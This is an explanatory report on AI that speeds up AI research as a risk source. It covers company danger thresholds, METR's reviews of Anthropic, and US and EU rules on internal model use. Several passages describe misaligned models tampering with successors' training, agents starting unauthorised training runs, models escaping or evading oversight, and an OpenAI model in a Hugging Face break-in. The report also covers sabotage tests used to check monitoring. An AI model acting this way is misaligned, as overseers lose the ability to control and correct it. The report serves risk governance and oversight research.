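Evidence so far on whether AI helps people with weapons-related tasks is mixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites a test in which an OpenAI model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. Early studies of people using AI for weapons-related tasks found little or no effect, but a later one found substantial help. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out the danger.

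### Six points of comparison

| Question | Help with biological weapons | Help with cyberattacks | Research acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ability itself do harm? | Yes, if someone acts on the advice | Yes, and the model can carry out the attack | No, the harm comes through later models |
| Who is the dangerous user? | A malicious person, group or state | The same, or a model acting on its own | The developer, a rival with many chips, or a misaligned model |
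| Does harm need public release? | Usually, unless the weights leak | No | No |
| Do refusals help? | Yes, while the weights are secure | Partly, because defenders need the same skills | Very little |
| What can a test measure? | How much the model helps novices with safe tasks | Whether it can break into practice systems | How well it does research tasks, or how fast models are improving |
| Is the harm bounded by what the tested model can do? | Mostly | Mostly | No |

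A faster training program doesn't hurt anyone by itself. Scribner (2026) says in *What "RSI" means* that recursive self-improvement similarly isn't dangerous in itself, but becomes dangerous if people lose control of the models.

The dangerous user may also mean well. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) names three sources of danger: companies that aren't cautious enough, people who steal a model's weights, and misaligned AI inside a company. Checking customers' identities can help keep a model away from terrorists, but it doesn't prevent a developer from being careless.

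Most safeguards against biological misuse apply when a model reaches the public. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety policy requires protection against theft for a model with high biological ability, but requires safeguards against misuse only if people outside the company will use the model. Safeguards tied to release are less suited to hacking. The OpenAI model most active in the Hugging Face break-in was one the company never planned to release, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the policy. Such safeguards are least suited to AI that speeds up AI research, because it could do its most important work before any customer has seen it.

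Training a model to refuse requests from untrusted people also fails here, because the person asking for help is usually one of the developer's own researchers. The developer could make the public version refuse to help with AI research, but much of that research is ordinary programming, so the model would refuse many harmless requests from customers.

Tests for this risk are also further removed from the harm. In biology, a test can check whether novices can complete a safe version of the dangerous task. For AI research, evaluators also have to estimate how quickly better models will follow, what those models will be able to do and who will control them. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) quotes a threshold from Amazon's policy that describes full automation of the development of models that pose severe risks, such as faster progress on weapons and hacking methods.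 To assess how close its model was to that threshold, Amazon gave it machine-learning engineering tasks and ran simulations in which agents attacked safety weaknesses. These tests can measure a model's engineering skill, but not how much sooner a more dangerous model would arrive.

### Bounded and unbounded harm

The most important difference is that the tested model's own abilities limit the harm it can lead to with biological weapons, but not with AI research. Suppose 100 groups try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1% chance of success without AI. Testers remove a model's refusals and find that it raises the chance to 3%. If the weights leaked, there would be two extra successes on average. That would be terrible, but a government could estimate the number in advance from the test result and the number of groups.

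Suppose a research accelerator leaks instead. Tests show that it doesn't raise the 1% chance, so by the same calculation the leak adds no successes. But its new holder uses it to build a model that raises the chance to 3%, and then another that raises it to 20%. If the 100 groups get that last model, there will be 19 extra successes. Nobody could have found this by testing the leaked model for weapons knowledge, because the model that does the harm didn't exist yet.

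A bounded danger can still be large, since a single engineered virus could kill millions of people. The bound can also rise. Bengio and colleagues report that outside testers gave some models better tools and got more hacking ability out of them than pre-release tests had found. General models can also operate specialised biology software, so a model may become more dangerous as other people publish such software. In one survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

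A model that can hack can even help people get a more dangerous model. Karnofsky points out that thieves could use one stolen model to help steal the next. They would still need somebody else to build that next model, whereas someone with a model that speeds up AI research could build it themselves.

"Unbounded" also overstates the harm that most holders of a leaked model could do. A criminal group couldn't train a frontier successor, so the harm would mostly depend on what the stolen model could already do. The word fits a state or a large company much better, but even they would need months to build something worse. If governments knew about the leak, they would therefore have more time to react to a research accelerator than to a weapons adviser, which could be dangerous on the first day.

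### The case against a separate category

One objection to treating research acceleration as a separate risk is that it wouldn't kill anyone directly. People would die from a virus, an attack on a power grid or a misaligned AI, and those dangers are already on the list. Amazon's definition seems to support this objection, since it describes the danger of automated research in terms of weapons and hacking.

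The objection is right about adding up harms. Suppose a company estimates a 2% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic if progress continues at its usual pace and a 3% chance if AI research speeds up. If it expects the speedup, it should report 3%. Adding another percentage point for research acceleration would count the same deaths twice.

A cause can deserve its own safeguards even when the deaths it leads to are already counted under other causes. Smoking, for example, kills people through lung cancer, heart disease and other illnesses. Doctors don't add the deaths from smoking to the deaths from those diseases, but they still have good reasons to treat smoking as a problem in itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction in safety engineering. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in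 combination with other things. A hazard is a risk source that is harmful by nature, such as a pathogen. Research acceleration is better described as a risk source that makes several hazards worse.

Treating faster AI research as a common cause of several dangers also affects how much a safeguard seems to be worth. Suppose the acceleration adds one percentage point to each of the risks of a pandemic, a major cyberattack and a loss of control, and these increases don't overlap. A safeguard that removes half of the effect lowers the total risk by 1.5 points. A team that looks only at pandemics would count just half a point and might decide that the safeguard isn't worthwhile.

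Another objection is that ordinary progress would eventually create the same dangers. If AI would learn to design viruses in six years anyway, acceleration only makes that happen sooner. This objection is good where people would waste the extra time, but weaker where they would use it to build vaccine factories or learn to control their models. It also doesn't account for the larger lead that fast progress can give one company or country.

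Faster AI progress also makes safety tests go out of date sooner. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and leaves a safety margin equal to nine months of progress at the usual pace. If progress triples, the models use up that margin in three months, so the company would have to test at least twice as often. Forethought adds that employees might not have time to warn anyone if the company broke its own rules. By contrast, a model's skill in biology doesn't make the company's hacking tests less reliable.

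Critics also object that companies sell coding models to speed up programming, and some critics in Scribner's article regard self-improvement as little more than automated coding. This is a good argument against forbidding the ability, but the size of the effect still matters. A model that makes its developer 10% faster is an ordinary product, while one that makes it ten times as fast could leave the developer's safety policy useless within weeks. Choosing a threshold between the two is difficult.

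The best reason to keep research acceleration as a separate category is that it needs different safeguards. Forethought's list includes security that can stop a state, checks that a misaligned model isn't tampering with the training of its successors, and an outside organisation that must approve any decision to speed up sharply. Of these, only the security would also do much to stop a novice from making a virus. A filter that blocks questions about viruses does nothing to slow down automated research. A company that treated acceleration as part of its biological risk could therefore have excellent biological safeguards and still be unprepared for acceleration.

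### Four imaginary models

A company that tested only for help with weapons and hacking might well approve a model that refuses every question about weapons but speeds up AI research tenfold. The models that this model helps to build might not refuse the same questions. Whether the original model leads to disaster depends mostly on what its developer does with it, so testing the model alone can't show whether it will.

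A model that is expert in biology but useless for AI research is a clear example of a specific danger. Training it to refuse dangerous requests and securing its weights would both help a great deal. If it leaked, governments would know roughly what they were facing, and better defences would gradually make it less dangerous. It might still make discoveries that help someone design a worse biological weapon than any that exists today. But it couldn't build a more capable AI model to continue the work, so its own abilities would limit the danger.

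A model that speeds up only safety research would reduce the other dangers. A good threshold should therefore measure how fast AI capabilities improve, since one that counted any faster AI research would wrongly restrict such a model. It is harder to know whether such a model could exist. Forethought suggests that companies use at least twice as much inference compute on alignment as on improving capabilities, but says the two kinds of work may be hard to separate. For example, researchers developed training on people's ratings of a model's answers partly to make AI safer, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. A developer would have to check that a model built for safety research couldn't do ordinary AI research just as well.

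The last model only designs chips, so it belongs with the slower hardware loop. Forethought notes that the wait for new chips also slows competition between companies. A thief would gain little from the model without access to an advanced chip factory. The model therefore doesn't need the same emergency safeguards, unless it could also rewrite software to run faster on existing chips.

### How Karnofsky and the International AI Safety Report classify it

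Karnofsky gives research acceleration a category of its own. He uses the word "tripwire" for an ability that would call for strong and possibly costly safeguards, and he proposes six:

- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping states with moderate resources to develop far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, much more cost-effective
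- raising such a state's hacking ability to the level of the best intelligence services
- finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster
- automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up

Karnofsky includes an AI ability only if it has a plausible path to very large damage, such as a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. The ability must also need safeguards that are hard to put in place, have a clear test, and be likely to emerge fairly soon. He thinks the case for very high damage is weaker for hacking than for biological weapons. He calls the worst outcomes of fast AI research speculative and highly debatable, but includes the ability to speed up research because so many risks could develop at once.

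He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on a feedback loop. Developers are especially likely to train their models to do AI research, and models can run experiments on a computer and get results quickly. AI may therefore become good at AI research before it becomes good at robotics or surveillance research. A test for AI research ability could then give early warning of other dangerous research abilities, even if an intelligence explosion is impossible. This is a strong argument for testing the ability but a weaker one for treating it as a catastrophic risk in itself.

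Karnofsky has a stake in how AI companies handle these questions. His paper discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has since joined Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* discusses. He presents the list as a sketch that further analysis might overturn.

Bengio and colleagues classify risks by how the harm comes about, using three categories: malicious use, which includes biological weapons and cyberattacks; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. Research acceleration isn't in any of them. It appears mainly in a chapter on what AI might be able to do by 2030, as one reason why progress is hard to predict. They cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of progress, at the 2018–2024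 pace, would soon fit into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median answer of 20%, and people with a strong record in general forecasting gave 8%. In the chapter on risks, Bengio and colleagues mention automated AI research only as something that could speed up a loss of control.

This arrangement avoids double counting, and it made more sense when the evidence was thinner. The report covers research published before December 2025, so it could not include METR's work at Anthropic. But someone who used the report's list of risks to decide what to test would leave out research acceleration. Of the 12 company policies that Bengio and colleagues compare, six cover automated AI research or self-improvement, though Microsoft's treats it as part of a broader category.

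OpenAI has used both approaches. Its *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and cyber abilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets risk levels for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with no separate level for AI research. Under the second framework, the imaginary tenfold accelerator would count as a risk only if someone linked it to one of those four harms.

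## Where AI companies set the danger threshold for research acceleration

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. A developer can apply a biological weapons threshold by testing a single model for a single skill. Research acceleration is a change of pace across many models, so the developer also has to choose what to measure and what to compare it with. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made different choices. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold.

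### What a threshold has to specify

A developer could measure how well a model does research tasks, how productive its researchers are, how fast its software improves, or how fast its models improve overall. These measures can differ widely. In the formula Cotra used for Anthropic, software progress grows with the square root of research labour. If AI doubles researchers' productivity, software improves about 1.4 times as fast. If software supplies half of all progress, the models improve about 1.2 times as fast.

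The choice of baseline matters just as much. Three invented companies show why:

| Company | Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI help | Compared with the old pace | Compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, where ideas have become harder to find | 1 | 0.5 | Same | Double |
| B, which has bought far more chips | 2 | 2 | Double | Same |
| C, where AI has sped up research | 2 | 1 | Double | Double |

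Company B would cross a threshold that compares the current pace of progress with the past, even though AI contributes nothing there. If the threshold instead compares the current pace with what it would be without AI's help, company A would cross it, although its models are improving no faster than before.

A threshold also has to leave time to act. Suppose a company needs 12 months to protect its weights against foreign states, and expects the danger to arrive 6 months after it crosses the threshold. It has to start work 6 months before the threshold, so it needs an earlier warning sign. And it has to decide beforehand what it will do, including whether it will stop if the protections aren't ready.

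### How Anthropic's test changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its safety policy in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and one for models that could dramatically speed up progress. On February 10, 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first level. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in a note on its website that this possibility was getting harder to rule out, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It rewrote the whole policy two weeks later.

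The threshold in the new version, 3.0, was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. By Cotra's formula, a company's researchers could be twice as productive when its models were improving only 1.2 times as fast. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities improving twice as fast.

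Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It gives two ways to cross the threshold:

1. Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, and AI's part in research is a plausible explanation for much of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

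For the second route, the new pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest rate it has actually seen under those conditions, over at least three generations of models. Only C of the three invented companies would meet this requirement.

A footnote explains what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies "effective" compute by nine. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, multiplying effective compute by 81. If training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would normally take three years. Software progress would therefore have to triple in speed, not just double, to meet the threshold.

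Anthropic wrote the July revision partly to exclude cases like company A. It argues that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, progress will most likely stay steady. That is reasonable for a test meant to detect the start of an explosion, but less satisfactory for the danger that people lose oversight of the research, which depends more on who does the work than on how fast it goes. Company A's staff might understand very little of how their models were developed, and under the policy's first route this would count only once AI could replace all of them.

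Anthropic's clarifications in April and July both made the threshold harder to cross than the other reading would have. This could look like a company raising the threshold as it gets closer to crossing it. Each change has a sensible justification, and Anthropic published its reasons, but the company wrote, interpreted and revised a test that it then had to apply to itself. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

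### What Anthropic has to do once it crosses

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low.

Anthropic plans ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. It also intends to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or models, and training that departs from its published principles. It will test its models systematically for misalignment, and improve its internal testing until it finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find them. It will publish what it finds, subject to review by at least one independent expert.

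Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at around RAND's fourth level, one above the level that its own protections roughly match. The developer should also be able to show that no malicious insider, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe with the models. It should also show that its models don't have dangerous goals, while allowing for the fact that AI systems may have produced, and perhaps manipulated, much of the evidence.

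Anthropic says it can't commit to these measures on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument is partly convincing, but every leading developer can make it, and if they all act on it, none will adopt the stricter measures.

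The policy has two exceptions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, it will delay its work until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon build one has already made that case, it will match their protections, and delay if necessary. To apply either exception, Anthropic must know what its rivals have built but not released, and the policy acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack this information. Because several developers have similar capabilities, the first exception may never apply.

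At least one outside reviewer must assess a nearly complete version of a risk report if the report covers models past the threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. This requirement doesn't depend on what rivals do. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish criticism, but not confidential information.

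### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI has treated self-improvement as a danger since the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023. Transformer quotes its warning that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". The April 2025 version has two levels. A model reaches one of them, High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against what those researchers could do in 2024.

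OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as full recursive self-improvement, shown by either of two signs. The leading indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

Google DeepMind also has two levels, but it separates acceleration from automation. In its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, developers reach the acceleration level when they have used AI to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The framework also extends safety reviews for these abilities to large-scale use inside the company.

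| Level | What has to happen | Compared with | Main safeguard | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, or AI could replace all research staff | Progress without much AI help | The company's own plan, with RAND level four recommended for the industry | Yes, based on expected progress (November 2026) |
| OpenAI, High | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled engineer | Researchers in 2024 | OpenAI's "High" security standard | Not by GPT-5 (August 2025) |
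| OpenAI, Critical | AI surpasses research scientists, or progress is five times as fast for months | Progress in 2024 | Stop development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Not by GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster | Historical progress | About RAND level three | Not by Gemini 4 Argon (2026) |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do any AI research team's work | The cost of the human team | About RAND level four | Not by Gemini 4 Argon (2026) |

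FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, cites the Gemini 4 Argon model card as the source for Google DeepMind's two answers. FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance of a reported crossing of the threshold by late 2027. A reported crossing differs from an actual one because Google DeepMind decides what counts as "substantially" faster.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5 is too old to show where the company stands now. Nobody has shown that a day of agent work is worth a day of a good engineer's time, but if it is, OpenAI is well past its High level, because it now uses 3.1 agent days for every human day. That possibility makes an up-to-date public assessment more important. OpenAI may also change the levels, since it was rewriting the policy in August.

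The three companies' thresholds are hard to compare. A developer could reach OpenAI's High level with almost no change in the overall pace of progress, while Anthropic's threshold requires that pace to double. OpenAI's Critical level requires the largest speedup, to five times the old pace, and has the strictest consequence. A company moving at three times its old pace would have passed Anthropic's threshold but might not have to stop under either policy.

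### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were not dangerous in this way. In May 2026 it examined the company's February risk report, which concluded that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion too if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating research in any important field.

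METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized the report for relying on a staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR wanted a larger sample, more finely graded answers, and other measures that might change before the survey results did. It wrote a second version of the review to account for Anthropic's planned corrections, but still concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

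METR could fall back on public experience with Opus 4.6 because customers had been using it for months. There is no such reassurance for models that only Anthropic's staff can use, which are the ones most likely to speed up research first.

By August, Anthropic still held that it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's account of its next risk report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's statements over several months, adds that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in the report. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speedup, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining it.

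METR, which saw the unredacted version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated from the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, judged the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

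Risk can still be low when the threshold is crossed, because the threshold is meant to give early warning. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates, so a decision about safeguards shouldn't depend on it.

How to apply the baseline makes a larger difference. METR's central estimates are that in October Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, but only about 1.6 times the pace it would have had without AI. Only the first figure is close to a doubling. Even so, Cotra, whom Zvi quotes, read METR's assessment alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is easier to defend because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress.

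Sam McCandlish gave Anthropic's first reply to METR on November 5. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

The next answer came in a legal document. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner follows one passage through three versions of its prospectus:

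- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened to it in the past. It also said that it might "imminently" meet its threshold.
- On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as past the threshold.

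The day before the last version came out, Anthropic published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

This statement reports a specific decision under a specific policy, so it is more informative than a vague warning in a prospectus, where companies have good legal reasons to list every conceivable risk. It still leaves out which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the decision. Anthropic promised further reports in the filing.

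### Proposals from outside the companies

Davidson's March 2025 proposal was meant for policies like these, but it differs from Anthropic's in two ways. It measures software progress instead of overall progress, so its threshold would be reached sooner. If software supplies half of all progress and compute grows as before, doubling the rate of software progress makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. The proposal also links the parts of the policy more closely. Companies would watch for warning signs and prepare protective measures before the threshold, and pause if they reached it without those measures in place.

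The prospect of a pause gives a company a strong reason to have its protections ready on time, but also a reason to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold. Davidson's version would therefore need outside checking even more than Anthropic's does.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, from April 2025, uses two thresholds with different safeguards. The first is the point at which AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. From then on, developers should:

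- keep a thorough human understanding of how they train and test their systems, including the parts that matter most for safety
- detect agents that seriously misuse the company's computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs
- quickly tell their government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges

At the second threshold, a small group with generic skills could use AI agents to reach catastrophic abilities within about a year. Developers should then also be able to stop people and AI systems from stealing their critical software. This order makes sense because oversight can fail as soon as AI does much of the research, while theft becomes a catastrophic risk of its own only when a thief could quickly turn what they stole into something worse. But security against states takes a long time to build, so a developer that started only at the second threshold would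 be too late.

All three leading companies probably already need these safeguards under the first threshold. That threshold has no number, so borderline cases are easy to dispute, but companies don't have to settle whether progress is 1.9 or 2 times as fast before improving their monitoring.

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tried to separate routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. Any rule in this area needs a distinction like this. A rule that counts every use of AI in research would cover all ordinary programming at an AI company, while one that counts only full automation would miss the acceleration that comes before it. Anthropic tries to cover both full automation and earlier acceleration with its two routes, one testing whether AI could do the work and the other testing how fast the work goes.

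### Whether anyone can see the threshold in time

A measure based on finished models always shows acceleration late. Zinner points out that by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind those models has already happened. A developer also needs several models to tell a new trend from a lucky result.

Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, and each usually scores three points higher than the last. Then progress doubles, so each new model gains six points. If a single score can easily be three points too high or too low, the company can't tell from the first model after the change whether progress has sped up. It might need three models, or nine months, to be fairly sure. By then it would have made as much progress as it used to make in 18 months.

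In a real explosion, nine months could be too long to confirm that the pace of progress has doubled. In the growth model's fast example, where nine doublings of software quality take about 17 months, the pace doubles after about nine and a half months. The remaining doublings take less than eight months, so a company that needed nine months to confirm the change would find out after the explosion was over. OpenAI's lagging indicator would leave even less time. Progress would reach five times its original pace after about 15 months, leaving only about two months to confirm that it had stayed there for the "several" months the indicator requires.

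That example assumes unusually high returns to research labour. The same measures could work well in a slower loop, but a late warning also does less harm there.

Setting the threshold lower would help, since in the same example progress reaches 1.3 times its original pace about five months before it doubles. But a rise to 1.3 is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and a company that paused for every such rise would sometimes stop because of one good training run. Safeguards that take little effort, such as keeping better records, could start at the lower threshold, and more burdensome ones could wait for stronger evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier or easier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible, but doesn't set any.

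Developers can also monitor the research process itself, for example by tracking how much of it AI carries out from start to finish, how long each round of the feedback loop takes, or how often researchers accept an AI system's choice of experiment. These measures should change sooner than test scores do. Developers can't reliably convert any of them into a rate of progress, though, and the growing difficulty of measurement that Kinniment and colleagues describe could affect them too.

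Anthropic's decision to count expected progress is the most direct answer to the problem. It let the company declare the threshold met before it had proof from its current models, which a rule based only on observations would not have allowed. But the decision rests on a forecast, and a company that wants to keep going can always forecast slower progress. Outsiders can't tell whether it has done so for that reason unless someone independent sees the forecasts and can later report how accurate they were.

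## Laws and proposals for monitoring and pacing automated AI research

A law could require companies to show their forecasts to someone independent. But legislators wrote most AI rules for released products, and companies often use their best research models in-house first. Regulators can learn about a released model from customer complaints, outside tests and press reports, but when only a company's staff can use a model, they mostly know what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found gaps of this kind in all four of the American and European frameworks they compared.

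### What the laws require

Three American states have passed very similar laws. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, now *Public Act 104-0538*, takes effect the same day, but many of its duties begin only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

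The heaviest duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Each has to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things:

- how it reviews the risks before it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally"
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models
- how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

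In California and New York, the company must also send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the company can choose another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the state must agree to it.

Neither law requires a company to report how much of its research AI does. Both define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. A model that only speeds up research does none of these things. The definition arguably covers a developer whose research model contributes to an attack by a later model. But the risk must also be "foreseeable",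 and a company could argue that nobody can foresee what later models will do.

The rule on stolen weights has a larger gap, because a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A spy might secretly copy a model that speeds up AI research and hurt nobody for years, and the company wouldn't have to report the theft under that clause. Secret thefts are also the most likely to undermine a pause.

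The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET notes that the Code is voluntary. The Code goes further than the state laws in two ways. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when looking for large-scale risks. It also classifies the theft of a model's weights, or the model's escape with them, as a serious security breach that companies should report within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

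The EU's rules less clearly cover a model that never leaves the company. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places one on the market. But under the Act's preamble, a model counts as on the market once the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the company's own use. Kwon and Casper think this covers most internal models, since companies normally connect them to tools and other software. They also think the Act's research exemption is too narrow to cover work on the next commercial model. Even so, they find that under the Code, a company submits its most detailed report only when a model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

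| Rules | Internal use | AI research automation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Published framework, confidential summaries | No specific duty | Report within 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury |
| New York | The same, and the company must register | No specific duty | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Illinois | Published framework, yearly outside audit from 2028 | No specific duty in the framework | Framework must cover protection of unreleased weights |
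| EU Code | Risk assessment throughout a model's life | One of the abilities to consider | Report within five days |

### What the laws miss

No American state defines "extensively". A company might start with a few staff trying a new model and end with thousands of agents running on it, with no single day on which extensive use began. Kwon and Casper add that internal models can change daily, as staff train them on the company's own code and give them new tools. The company decides when these changes together require a report.

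Software can also improve a lot in three months when the feedback loop is fast. In the growth model's 17-month example, software quality doubles nearly four times in the last three months. A regulator who read summaries only at the start and end of that period would miss a more than tenfold improvement in between.

Officials can't easily check the summaries, because companies don't have to attach the underlying test results. Illinois has gone furthest in addressing this, by requiring a yearly audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. An earlier version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave auditors access to the unredacted versions of everything a company publishes under the law. But the audit covers compliance, so a company with a weak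 framework could pass by following it. The maximum fine in Illinois and New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) says that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face.

Bills before Congress would fill some of the gaps. According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports about an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This addresses the risk much more directly than the state laws do, though "unprompted" could exclude a model that speeds up research because its developer told it to. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would create national requirements to report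 confidentially on internal use and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could look at how a company uses a model internally, such as whether staff rely on its work or whether it can access sensitive systems. That would target the risk well, but the regulator would again depend on the company's description. A limit on the total inference compute a model uses internally would be easier to check and would directly restrict the number of automated researchers. But regulators would have to lower the limit often as models needed less compute to run.

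### Measuring automation from inside

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found no systematic reporting on how much research companies have automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements began as an AI system's idea. It also treats automated research as an existing security problem, because research agents can reach a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Somebody who took control of an agent could subtly change the company's later models.

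*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures that companies and outsiders could start to track. Some show how much work AI has taken over:

- the way a company divides its compute, since automation should shift it towards running AI internally
- spending on compute as a share of all research spending
- the actions that AI agents may take without a person's approval

Others concern what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A company could tell an AI system to sabotage test experiments, then record how often the company's monitoring detects the sabotage. It could also count the faults that reviewers missed in a random sample of AI-written code.

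Counting faults matters because oversight can get worse even as AI gets more reliable. Suppose AI makes 1,000 changes to a company's code each month, and 2% contain a fault that gets through review, leaving 20 hidden faults. A year later, the fault rate has halved to 1%, but AI makes 10,000 changes a month. That leaves 100 hidden faults a month, probably with no more people to look for them.

Some of the measures, such as the number of researchers a company employs, would give warning too late. People can become more valuable as AI takes over research, as long as it still needs them for a few important tasks, so a company could keep hiring until shortly before full automation. The paper recommends reading several measures together. If AI plays a growing part in major decisions and its work also contains more faults, that is more worrying than either change alone.

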